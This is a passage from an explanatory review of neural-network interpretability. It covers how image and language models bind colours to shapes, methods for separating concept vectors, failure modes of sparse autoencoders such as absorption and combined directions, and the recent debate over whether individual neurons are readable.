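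Their 36 vectors could show whether there is a conjunction part, meaning a part specific to each pairing of colour and shape. After subtracting the average, the vectors can vary in at most 35 dimensions. Plain sums of a colour part and a shape part use ten of these (five for colour and five for shape), which leaves 25 for conjunctions. The simplified classifier vectors in the steering table can't be used for this test because they keep only the ten main dimensions, on the assumption that these contain the sums. One would have to compute the averaged vectors twice, from different pictures, and check whether the part in the other 25 dimensions is the same both times. If it is, removing it from the activations would show whether the model needs it to keep the pairs apart.

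### Colour and binding in CLIP

The problem is harder for CLIP, because it compresses the whole picture into one vector and the caption into another, then compares the two by cosine similarity. The picture's vector no longer has separate patches to keep the objects apart.

Arias and colleagues, who counted CLIP's colour neurons, also tested how it assigns colours. They made 440,000 pictures of a single shape on a plain background and compared each with captions such as "The color of the object is red". When both object and background had a hue, CLIP matched the picture to the object's colour 83% of the time. When the caption was only the colour word, it matched the picture to the object's colour 20% of the time and to the background's 79%. This difference suggests that the image vector records, to some extent, which colour belongs to the object.

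CLIP almost never chose white, grey or black when the image also contained a hue. For a white, grey or black object on a coloured background, it gave the object's colour in 0.15% of cases and the background's in 99.8%. Written words also caused errors. When Arias and colleagues tested it on colour names printed in a colour other than the one named, on a white background, it chose the named colour 81% of the time and the colour of the letters 17%. These errors are mostly failures to name colours rather than to bind them to shapes.

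Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) tested binding directly in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*. They showed CLIP scenes with two objects and had it choose between the correct caption and one with the properties swapped. It chose correctly 50–56% of the time on three sets of synthetic pictures, where guessing gives 50%. But linear classifiers could identify the colour or other property of a given object with 95–99% accuracy from the image vector alone, and with 99–100% accuracy from the caption vector. The researchers concluded that both vectors contain the binding, but in forms that don't match.

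They then left CLIP unchanged and trained a single matrix to transform its caption vectors, using swapped captions as negative examples. Accuracy rose to 94–97%, which is strong evidence that the information was already in CLIP's vectors. The gains were smaller on real photographs, where accuracy rose from 63% to 69% on one test of attributes and from 62% to 74% on one with swapped words.

The classifier results are less striking than they look. Koishigarina and colleagues compare them with a chance level of 12% for eight colours, but a vector that recorded both colours without recording which shape had which would already allow about 50%. They also trained a version of CLIP to recognise properties without linking them to objects, and classifiers still reached 66% on its image vectors and 85% on its caption vectors. Some binding information apparently survives even when training does not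 reward keeping it.

Much more of the information about which colour belongs to which shape is lost in crowded scenes. In *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) drew 18 coloured shapes per picture and measured how much information a vector contains about which colours and shapes are combined, beyond which ones are present. They mainly studied DINOv2, another image network.

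| Source | Readout | Share of binding information |
|---|---|---|
| Summary vector | Linear | 0.8% |
| Summary vector | Quadratic (uses products of entries) | 37.9% |
| Summary vector | Deep network | 42.4% |
| All patch vectors | Attention, then quadratic | 94.1% |

So the patches contain nearly all the information, but most of it doesn't reach the summary, and a linear classifier can recover almost none of what does. In a similar test, CLIP scored 48% and DINOv2 scored 42%. Huang and colleagues caution that a probe measures what one can extract from a network, which may be more than the network uses.

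*Is CLIP ideal?* offers a proof that no embedding space like CLIP's can represent both basic content and which attributes belong to which object. The proof first shows that the vector for two objects must be the sum of their individual vectors. That step alone does not rule out binding, because the sums for the two scenes still differ if the object vectors contain a conjunction part. The impossibility result must therefore also depend on assumptions about how an attribute changes an object's vector.

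Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) found in *How can embedding models bind concepts?* that CLIP's vectors have such a conjunction part. Sums of object vectors accounted for up to 84% of the variation in image vectors of two-object scenes, while sums of separate property vectors accounted for up to 71%. When the researchers subtracted the property vectors from each scene's vector, classifiers' accuracy fell from 94% to 5% for properties but only from 96% to 85% for objects. If the scene vectors were just sums of property vectors, the subtraction would have left nothing to identify the objects by. In an untrained network, however, the same subtraction only lowered object accuracy from 71% to 66%, so a conjunction part can arise without learning.

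CLIP's conjunctions also follow no simple rule. Uselis and colleagues trained a small network to predict CLIP's vectors from lists of properties, then tested it on scenes made only of combinations it had not seen. Classifiers could usually identify the properties from the predicted vectors, but for CLIP's image vectors they identified the objects with at most 20% accuracy. CLIP seems to have something close to a separate code for each pair. That would explain why its image and caption vectors don't match, since the two halves of the model would have no common rule for building them.

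When the researchers trained models of the same general design from scratch on synthetic scenes, some learned such a rule. These models also compare vectors by cosine similarity, yet they recognised unseen combinations almost perfectly after training on enough others. They needed to see about half of the objects when there were 400 possible ones, and about 30–40% when there were 2,500 or more. Formulas that multiply property vectors entry by entry predicted these models' scene vectors much better than sums did. Across about 500 models, the products fitted best in those that generalised best. A formula of this kind failed to recover the objects in CLIP.

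## Can a mixed vector be separated into single concepts?

A researcher who suspects that a vector for red also represents "triangle" can draw red squares and green triangles and compute a new vector from them. Such examples are often impossible to create with photographs, so researchers have looked for ways to separate concepts using existing examples, or without any labels.

### Pushing vectors to right angles

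Erogullari and colleagues find the vectors for all labelled concepts together instead of one at a time. Training reduces a loss with two parts:

L = L_CAV + α·L_orth

The first part measures how badly the vectors account for the activations of the examples. Minimizing it alone gives the difference of means. The second part adds up the squared cosine similarities between all the vectors, counting each pair twice. It is 0 only if every pair is at right angles. The number α sets the weight of the second part.

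This can work very well when the mixing comes only from the examples. In the seven-number model of E2, where only triangles could be red, the differences of means for red and triangle had a cosine similarity of 0.82. The pure vectors for red and triangle, (2, −1, −1 | 0, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0 | 3, −1, −1, −1), have the lowest L_CAV of all pairs of vectors at right angles. The same holds for any two concepts whose directions in the network are at right angles, as long as nothing else in the examples varies with them. In E3, the two vectors are identical, so there is no way to tell from the data which of them should turn towards red.

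Erogullari and colleagues tested the method on CelebA, the portraits with 40 labels, and on FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds. In FunnyBirds, they gave 70% of the birds with a given beak the same tail. They used the AUROC to measure how well each vector still detected its concept. This is the probability that a random picture with the concept scores higher than a random one without it. When they started from the differences of means, the vectors ended up at or very near right angles to each other in both datasets, and the AUROC fell only slightly.

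They also tried values of α from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰ on CelebA. Small values raised the average AUROC a little. Between about 10⁻⁴ and 1, the vectors ended up at right angles to each other and still detected their concepts better than without the penalty. At larger values, the AUROC dropped sharply. The second part of the loss then outweighs the first, and random vectors at right angles to each other satisfy that second part perfectly.

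A high AUROC is weak evidence that a vector points in the right direction, because Pahde and colleagues found that the vectors that detected a concept best were not the ones closest to its true direction. The steering experiments are more informative. The original necktie vector also added moustaches and glasses to portraits, while the new one added a necktie without them, though the evidence for this is a few example images. In the network that used timestamps as a clue to blond hair, removing the original timestamp vector lowered accuracy on clean pictures. With the new vector, the network did well on both clean pictures and pictures with timestamps.

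### When right angles are wrong

The penalty pushes concept vectors toward right angles, even though some concepts overlap. Suppose the network's directions for "smiling" and "mouth slightly open" are 60 degrees apart because smiling partly consists of opening the mouth. If the penalty turns each vector 15 degrees away from the other, each still has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with its old direction, so the AUROC may hardly change. But the similarity between the new smiling vector and the true direction for an open mouth falls from 0.5 to 0.26. Adding the new vector would therefore open the mouth less than a real smile does.

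In CelebA, the penalty reduced the AUROC most for "young" and raised it most for "pale skin". The drop for "young" is plausible, since age shows in many of the other labeled facial features.

Opposed concepts cause a different problem. The vectors for three exclusive colours, (2, −1, −1), (−1, 2, −1) and (−1, −1, 2), all lie in one plane, where at most two vectors can be at right angles to each other. Adding (1, 1, 1) to each gives (3, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 3), which are at right angles. But adding a brightness vector of the same length would satisfy the penalty just as well, and all three colours would then also mean "bright". If the network has a red–green opponent channel, the penalty would erase a contrast that the network uses.

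Erogullari and colleagues partly address this with a second number, β, that changes the penalty for chosen pairs of concepts. Because the loss squares β, setting it to 100 makes a pair count 10,000 times as much as the others, while a β below 1 lets related concepts stay close. But the researcher has to know in advance which concepts are related, which is often what they wanted to learn from the vectors.

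### Separating the meanings of one neuron

An earlier method needs no concept labels. In *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023) started from a single polysemantic neuron and looked for a separate direction for each of its meanings. They used a late layer of the image network Inception V3 and averaged each of the layer's 2,048 channels over all positions.

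The researchers first collected the 100 images that activated the neuron most, and measured the distances between the whole layer's activation vectors for these images. A clustering algorithm then merged nearby images into groups until the remaining groups were farther apart than a chosen threshold. The k-means algorithm sorted the images again into the same number of groups, and the researchers removed outliers and any group with fewer than five images. They then averaged the activation vectors in each remaining group and scaled the average to length 1 to get a concept vector.

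Neuron 35 responded to apples and to sports scenes, and three of its top images showed net-like patterns. The method discarded the net images because there were too few of them, and returned one vector for apples and one for sports. Neuron 1 responded to underwater scenes, and depending on the threshold, scuba divers either got their own vector or were grouped with the other underwater scenes. In a small test, eight people always spotted the image that came from a different vector of the same neuron, and they agreed with the researchers' labels 97% of the time.

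The result shows that images can be far apart in a layer even if one neuron responds strongly to all of them. But the vectors are plain averages of positive examples only, so the apple vector also contains whatever else the apple pictures have in common.

The method would also fail on a combined encoding, such as a "red and triangle" vector, because the top images all show both concepts and so form a single group. The top images for neuron 35, by contrast, fall into separate groups because they show either apples or sports.

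### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for the directions of a whole layer at once, without labels. (The dispute over whether neurons are readable enough to make SAEs unnecessary is a separate matter.) It first turns an activation vector a into a longer list f, whose entries researchers call latents, and then tries to rebuild a from it:

f = ReLU(W_enc·a + b_enc)

a′ = W_dec·f + b_dec

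Training reduces the squared error of a′ plus a penalty on the latents:

loss = |a − a′|² + λ·Σ fᵢ

The sum is the L1 penalty. The latents can't be negative, so this penalty pushes most of them to 0. Each latent's column in W_dec is its learned direction, the vector it adds to the reconstruction. The matching row of W_enc determines when the latent is active. The column therefore resembles what Haufe and colleagues call a pattern, and the row resembles what they call a filter. Researchers usually fix the length of each column at 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the latents and lengthening the columns. In a common variant, TopK, the SAE keeps only the k largest latents and needs no L1 penalty.

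After training, researchers name a latent based on the inputs that activate it most. A name such as "red" is a guess about what the latent's direction represents, because training optimizes the direction to rebuild activations with few latents rather than to match named concepts.

### Why sparsity can favour "red square"

Suppose a layer represents three colours and four shapes with seven directions of length 1, at right angles to each other, and each input shows one object. A red square then has the activation vector red + square. An SAE can learn the seven directions, or it can learn one direction for each of the twelve combinations. Since red + square has length √2, the combined direction of length 1 is (red + square)/√2, and its latent must be √2, about 1.41, to reconstruct the vector.

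| | Separate directions | Combined directions |
|---|---|---|
| Directions needed | 7 | 12 |
| Active per object | 2 | 1 |
| L1 cost per object | 2 | 1.41 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

Both sets rebuild every object perfectly, so the penalty favours the combined set if the SAE has at least twelve latents. TopK favours it too, because it leaves one more latent available. With a third property, such as size, the combined set would lower the penalty from 3 to 1.73 but would need many more directions.

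A researcher who looks for one latent that means "red" won't find it in the combined set and might wrongly conclude that the network has no general representation of red.

Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, tested this on a toy network with two sets of two features, which we can think of as two colours and two shapes. The network, which had two hidden neurons, placed the colours at opposite ends of one axis and the shapes at opposite ends of the other. Most of the SAEs they trained learned the diagonals between the axes, which stand for pairs such as "red square". When 75% of the inputs contained only one feature, the SAEs found the single features more often, but not reliably.

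The first version of this experiment is weak evidence because both features in a pair always had the same strength, so every input lay exactly on a diagonal. A commenter pointed out that this made the diagonals the natural description of the data, and Anders agreed. In the second version, the two strengths varied independently, and the SAEs learned the diagonals even more consistently.

The researchers also tried penalizing the cosine similarities between the learned directions, much as Erogullari and colleagues do, but it didn't help. The four diagonals have the same similarities to one another as the four original directions, because they are the same cross turned by 45 degrees. Erogullari and colleagues avoid this problem because their labels determine which way each vector should point.

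In a real language model nobody knows the true directions, so the evidence is less direct. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained a second SAE on the 49,152 directions learned by an SAE for GPT-2. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 directions and used about four of them to rebuild each original one. The direction for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into parts such as scientists, famous people, "German" and words starting with a capital E. Given such a list of parts, a language model chose the matching direction from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

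The parts accounted for only 55% of the variation in the original directions. Many latents are evidently related to simpler ones, but the other 45% of the variation could be specific to the combination. If the network has a code for "red square" beyond the sum of red and square, as Uselis and colleagues found in CLIP, an SAE that learns a combined direction may be describing the network correctly.

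### Splitting and absorption

When one concept includes others, a general latent can be replaced by several specific ones, a problem called feature splitting. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima et al., 2025) describes a latent for punctuation marks that splits into latents for commas, full stops and question marks, leaving none for punctuation in general.

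In feature absorption, the latent for a general concept remains but fails to activate on some examples of that concept. Suppose a layer represents a red object as r and a crimson one as r + c, where r and c have length 1 and are at right angles. The accurate solution has one latent for r, active on both objects, and another for c, so the penalty for a crimson object is 2. If a single latent for (r + c)/√2 handles crimson, the penalty is again only 1.41, and the latent for r must be inactive on crimson. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* gives a general version of this result, in which absorption lowers the penalty without making the reconstruction worse.

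The SAE can keep the first latent inactive on crimson by using r − c as that latent's row in W_enc, which gives 1 for red and 0 for crimson. The latent's learned direction is still r, so someone who examines only the direction would call the latent "red", although it is active for "red but not crimson". The penalty on the latents can therefore also produce a contrastive encoding.

In a small language model trained on children's stories, Bussmann and colleagues found that one latent in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 300 latents responded to female words, such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer responded to "Lily", which had its own latent. A researcher relying on the larger SAE could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't treat Lily as female.

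### Attempts to avoid combined directions

Bussmann and colleagues' own solution, the Matryoshka SAE, is named after Russian nesting dolls. Their largest version had 65,536 latents, but the first 2,048 also had to rebuild the activations on their own, as did the first 6,144, and so on. If "red" is in the first group and "crimson" is not, the first group can rebuild the activations for crimson objects only if the red latent is active on them, so the reconstruction error rises when it is inactive.

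They measured absorption in the language model Gemma-2-2B using first letters. For example, they checked how often a latent for "starts with S" failed to activate on a word starting with S because a latent for that particular word activated instead. With 40 active latents on average, the absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK, a standard SAE that limits the number of active latents across a batch of inputs. Reconstruction was slightly worse, accounting for 70% of the variation instead of 72%, and training took about 50% longer.

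*C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty for each latent and the latent whose direction is most similar to it. The penalty is their squared cosine similarity multiplied by a measure of how active the two latents are across a batch. If the directions for red (r) and crimson's extra part (c) are at right angles, the penalty is zero. The absorbed solution is penalised because it uses r and (r + c)/√2, which have a similarity of 0.71. "Red square" and "red circle" are also penalised, with a similarity of 0.5. The table shows averages over five training runs on Gemma-2-2B. OrtSAE is an earlier method that penalises similar directions regardless of how active their latents are.

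| SAE | Absorption rate | Average similarity to the nearest direction | Preservation of the model's output (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.962 |
| Matryoshka | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.960 |
| OrtSAE | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.962 |
| C²R | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.963 |

Matryoshka SAEs have the least absorption, and they preserve the output only very slightly less well than C²R. Jin and colleagues argue that this slight difference gives C²R the best balance. The difference in absorption between C²R and OrtSAE is within the uncertainty of the five runs. How much these differences matter depends on the model. Even the standard SAE had an absorption rate of only 0.007 in Qwen3-8B, compared with 0.15 in Llama-3-8B.

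Jin and colleagues treat low similarity between directions as a sign that latents represent simple concepts. The toy experiment with the diagonals shows that this inference can fail. They also acknowledge that C²R may suppress distinct features whose directions partly agree, such as perhaps red and orange. The penalty on concept vectors has the same weakness.

*MetaSAEs* (2026) penalises a latent if a few other directions can rebuild its direction, rather than pushing all pairs of directions apart equally. *Tree SAE* (2026) trains the SAE to learn a hierarchy of general and specific features. *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (2026) fixes the concepts in advance. This removes the incentive to combine them, but the SAE can no longer discover unexpected ones.

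### Good scores from random networks

It is hard to tell from the usual scores whether an SAE has found the network's own concepts. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of them with random weights. A language model then described each latent from examples, and the score measured how well it could use the description to recognise where the latent was active. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the random networks scored similarly to the trained ones. The scores fell to near chance only when the researchers gave every word a new random vector each time it occurred.

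A random network has learned nothing about language, but it still turns the same word into similar activations. An SAE can therefore find a latent for the word "red", and the description "active on the word red" will be accurate. A good score for a description shows that the latent has a recognisable trigger, but not that the network learned the concept or uses it.

Heap and colleagues state that their experiment doesn't rule out SAEs finding more in trained networks than in random ones. They also measured how many different words activated each latent. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while in random models they mostly still responded to only one or a few.

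Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network but made parts of the SAE random. In some versions, the directions an SAE normally learns stayed fixed at their random starting values, and in others they could move only a limited distance. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for changing a chosen fact in the model's output, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained SAEs. The directions in the limited versions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values, so training could still determine up to 36% of a direction's squared length.

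One worrying test of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) used artificial data, so the researchers knew the right answer. They built activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. Three of the four types of SAE, including Matryoshka, accounted for 71% of the variation but found only 7–9% of the directions, almost all of them common ones. The fourth type, TopK, found 43%. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations well even when most of its directions are wrong, and rare concepts are the most likely to be missing.

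### Checks for any vector

None of these methods guarantees that a vector has only one meaning, but a researcher can test a vector for the concept "red" in several ways, whether it comes from labelled examples or an SAE.

The quickest way to check a vector for red is to measure its cosine similarity to vectors for related concepts, such as green, orange, and any shape that often occurs with red. The result needs a baseline, because the vectors for three equally common, mutually exclusive colours should have similarities of about −0.5 just from how researchers make them. A similarity of −0.5 with green therefore means little, but 0.5 with "triangle" would need explaining. Researchers can also check when an SAE latent is active, for example by showing the network crimson, scarlet and brick-red objects and looking for any that don't activate it.

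If the vector comes from labelled examples, the researcher can make it again with a different set of negative examples. For a vector meant to represent red, the first negative set might contain random pictures, and the second might contain objects with the same shapes as the red ones but in other colours. Comparing two vectors made from different random samples of the same negative set shows how much they differ because of sampling noise. If the vectors from the two negative sets differ much more than that, part of the vector's meaning comes from the choice of negatives.

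The researcher can repeat the procedure at several layers to see whether a conclusion depends on which layer was used. They can check whether each layer's vector detects red in combinations missing from its examples, such as red stars, and whether the vectors all affect the network's outputs in the same direction.

The most demanding check is to intervene by adding the vector to the network's activations for a green square, then checking its outputs for colour and shape. The colour should change from green to red, and the shape should stay the same. The colour change alone isn't enough, since the original necktie vector also produced neckties. A random vector of the same length should have much less effect on the colour. If possible, the researcher should also paint the square red in the picture and check that this changes the activations in the same way.

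## Do today's models need groups of neurons, or can single neurons be read?

Researchers turned to SAEs because single neurons seemed unreadable. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. In the small language model it examined, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for how well a person could explain it. The same year, an OpenAI project found that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure.

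Nick Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project, now thinks the field gave up on neurons too early. Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which the interpretability company Goodfire published in October 2026, argues that most neurons have one main job. If so, researchers could study many layers directly, without training a second network.

### Two hundred neurons for one task

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already published evidence for this view in January. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, they asked how many neurons Llama 3.1 8B needs to make a verb agree with its subject. The model should score "are" higher than "is" after "The parents" and lower after "The parent". Some sentences contained a distracting second noun, such as "cars" in "The secretaries near the cars".

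The researchers estimated each neuron's effect on the difference between the two scores, using 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence types. They kept the neurons with the largest effects, called a circuit, and set all others to their average activation. They then tested the circuit on 40 new pairs:

faithfulness = (difference with circuit − baseline) / (difference with full model − baseline)

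The baseline is the difference when every neuron is set to its average activation. If the baseline is 0, the full model's difference is 4 and the circuit's is 3.8, the faithfulness is 3.8/4, or 0.95. A circuit of about 200 neurons, in a model with about 459,000, had a faithfulness close to 1. A neuron counts twice if it matters at two words. Setting only those 200 neurons to their average activations almost removed the difference. Circuits made of SAE latents were no smaller.

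Earlier comparisons favoured SAEs partly because they treated the entries of a layer's output as its neurons. The layer computes that output by multiplying its neurons' activations by a matrix, then adds it to the residual stream. When Arora and colleagues used the activations themselves, the circuits became about 100 times smaller, presumably because only the activations have meaningful axes. A better method of estimating each neuron's effect removed the SAEs' remaining advantage.

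A circuit of 200 incomprehensible neurons would have passed the same test, so the researchers also examined a task in which the model names the capital of the state that contains a given city. They found small sets of neurons for the intermediate steps, such as getting from the city to the state, and changing these neurons' activations changed the answer.

### Two poles per neuron

Cammarata counts neuron poles instead of neurons. A neuron in most current language models calculates two weighted sums of its input, a gate g and a second number u, and combines them:

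a = SiLU(g) · u, where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e⁻ᵍ)

SiLU(g) is close to g when g is large and positive, and close to 0 when g is large and negative.

| g | u | Activation a |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.7 |
| 3 | −2 | −5.7 |
| −3 | 2 | −0.3 |
| −3 | −2 | 0.3 |

The gate determines whether the neuron responds strongly, and u determines the sign of a strong response. The neuron then adds a·w to the residual stream, where w is a fixed vector, so the sign of a determines whether the neuron adds or subtracts a multiple of w.

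Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, explain why the two poles can respond to different things. When the gate is wide open, the activation a is roughly g·u, which equals [(u + g)² − (u − g)²]/4. It is therefore strongly positive when u + g is large and strongly negative when u − g is far below 0. The input directions corresponding to u + g and u − g are nearly at right angles.

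One way to handle contrast is to interpret a neuron's positive and negative activations, its two poles, separately. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 for red objects and −5 for green ones. The neuron responds to two colours, but each pole responds to only one. The network still represents the contrast, because a green object pushes the residual stream in exactly the opposite direction from a red one. A later layer that reads the direction w gets "red, not green".

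The result also depends on whether we count neurons or poles. In the toy network with one hidden neuron, red made the neuron positive and blue made it negative. This was a clear case of superposition, but the new method would count two poles with one job each. If 90% of poles have one job and the two poles of a neuron are independent, 81% of neurons have one job at each pole, and in most of those the two jobs may well differ. The 1.7% and 90% figures therefore measure different quantities, and they also come from different models and tools.

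### Where the 90% comes from

In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that 90% of neuron poles had one main job, though many also responded to a few related things. About 7% had two related jobs, and roughly 2–4% remained unexplained. In small samples limited to strong activations, the share of poles that were not arbitrary mixtures rose to about 97%.

Cammarata stresses that these percentages depend on how many of the weak activations one includes. One neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Some of its other activations looked unrelated, but the neuron was often detecting that "boat" would be the next word. The tool had missed this because it used only the preceding text.

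Shabalin and Piotrowski tested how well one can tell apart the texts that activate different neuron poles. For texts that produced the strongest activations, neurons scored about as well as the features of a transcoder, which is similar to an SAE but is trained to reproduce a layer's output from its input. When the test also included texts that produced weaker activations, scores dropped noticeably more for neurons than for transcoder features.

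Whether the *Titanic* and steam engines are one concept or two depends partly on the definition of "concept". Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that is identifiable across contexts and may have no human name. By this definition, almost any consistent group of inputs might qualify. A more informative question is whether someone who knows a neuron's description can predict what the neuron will do.

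### Were the cats and cars a V shape?

Cammarata also reexamines the evidence from image networks, including the neuron in GoogLeNet (which the essay calls InceptionV1) that responds to cats and cars. In 2020, Olah, Cammarata and their colleagues had concluded from images generated to activate the neuron that it didn't detect something cats and cars share.

Gao Yunyi (2026), in the Chinese news report *推翻一切！*, explains why Cammarata no longer trusts those images. The algorithm that generates them can make any change that raises a neuron's activation. The network's training photographs include so many cats and dogs that whiskers and fur can appear in the images for other neurons. Cammarata's team kept the generated images closer to the activations that real photographs produce, and also looked for images that lower the neuron's activation. According to the report, the neuron detects V shapes.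 Fox faces, flames and the water jets of fireboats raise its activation, while balls, wheels and round faces lower it.

The flames and water jets are the most convincing evidence for the label "V shape", since they are neither cats nor cars. But it's easy to find a label that broad after looking at the pictures. A stricter test would measure the response to plain drawings of a V and to cars with a rounded front.

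In a second example, a circuit appeared to pass the signal from a car neuron to a group of dog neurons. The researchers took this to mean that the network stored "car" in a combination of unrelated neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. Gao reports that Cammarata's team now finds that the "dog" neurons detect whether something faces the camera and is symmetrical, which helps in recognising both cars and dogs. According to Cammarata, no later neuron reads the combination, and nobody has published a second circuit of this kind.

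Many other neurons would need similar explanations. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) cites two from the image network ResNet-50. One responds to lipstick and wild boars, the other to clock faces, combination locks and tall birds that walk on the ground. The clocks and locks are both round dials, but it is harder to see what the birds have in common with them.

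### How a neuron might grow

Cammarata's alternative to superposition is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with one meaning and extends to related ones, and from those to others. For example, one neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Gao gives a visual example, in which a neuron for yellow rapeseed flowers might spread to other yellow things, to round things, to a dog in a field of flowers, and finally to broccoli.

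If superposition explains why a neuron has several meanings, those meanings may be unrelated, as long as they rarely occur together. But if the neuron gained them through recursive generalization, each meaning should be close to at least one other, and training should add them in a sensible order. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1, tracked the least readable neurons he could find, and reports that they added meanings close to ones they already had.

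A neuron that grew in this way is still a poor detector, even if each step was sensible, because someone who uses it to find rapeseed also gets broccoli. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that superposition is only one possible cause of polysemantic neurons, so disproving superposition would not show that neurons have a single meaning.

Cammarata added modern architectural improvements to InceptionV1 without changing its size or training data, and found 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller versions had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, while the larger versions had a separate neuron for each kind. Gao describes another test in which Cammarata reduced an early layer of the original network from 480 neurons to 10 and trained it from scratch. All ten neurons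 were readable, and one covered curves and rings that had previously taken ten separate detectors.

The test with ten neurons provides little evidence about superposition, because almost every photograph contains curves and, in the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, concepts share neurons only if they are rare. Common concepts that occur together merged in that model too. The smaller versions of the whole network are better evidence because particular kinds of car are rare.

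Other evidence suggests that groups of neurons are needed. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used SAEs on the same network, found curve detectors that don't appear in single neurons, and split some polysemantic neurons into clearer parts. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that the main directions of variation in AlexNet explained the network better than its neurons did. AlexNet is even older than InceptionV1, so this result may be due to its architecture. But according to *MonoQPM* (2026), polysemantic neurons emerge reliably when there are more relevant concepts than neurons and the next layer reads from many neurons at once. Cammarata has therefore weakened the best-known examples of superposition in image networks, but hasn't shown that superposition never happens.

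### Removing the weak activations

If weak activations are harder to read, it matters whether the model needs them. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay. In this mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many small groups of neurons, called experts, and a router sends each word to a few of them. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to 0, the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%.

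Small increases in loss can still matter. Suppose the loss is 2.0, of which 1.7 reflects the unpredictability of text itself. An increase of 2.9% adds 0.058, or almost a fifth of the 0.3 that the model could still improve. If this improvable part shrinks by 10% whenever the training compute doubles, the increase is equivalent to training with slightly less than a third of the compute. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, made the same kind of argument against SAEs. Inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into a model usually did as much damage as cutting its training compute by more than 90%, so the neurons compare fairly well by this standard.

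inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the test on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. They allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token (a word or part of a word). Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more of them in total. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest model has about 1.3 million neurons and the smallest about 37,000, so the number kept still rose about twentyfold.

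| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons kept per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

These numbers are consistent with the 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues found for one grammatical distinction, which is a small part of what a model computes about a word. They probably overstate how many neurons matter, since the test keeps the strongest activations, which aren't always the most important. Still, nobody could read 286,000 neurons for every word, even if each had a perfect label.

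inneratom-ai also question the 92.2%. Tigges and colleagues left one "shared expert", which processes every word, untouched. Counting it, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, 12% were enough. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the apparent selectivity of the neurons came from the router, which had already sorted the words. They have not yet tested this in the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where routing depends much less on the word itself.

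### Can a description predict a neuron?

Tigges and colleagues define a neuron's function mainly by its role in the network, and only secondarily by whether the texts that activate it are similar. They traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later neurons use its output, then grouped activations with similar roles into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one with by far the largest effect. For instance, a neuron for Colorado had a rare second mode for tornadoes. The researchers acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

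AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron by running experiments on it, and the researchers tested the descriptions in three ways:

- Given only the description, another model distinguished text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
- The researchers switched the neuron off and replaced it with activations predicted from the description. In the strong range, this repaired 73% of the damage that any such replacement could have repaired.
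- From the descriptions, a model wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The first test is fairly easy because random text is seldom about Colorado. Using text about neighbouring states would make it harder. The other two tests are more demanding, since a vague description would not predict how strong each activation is or lead to texts with record-high activations.

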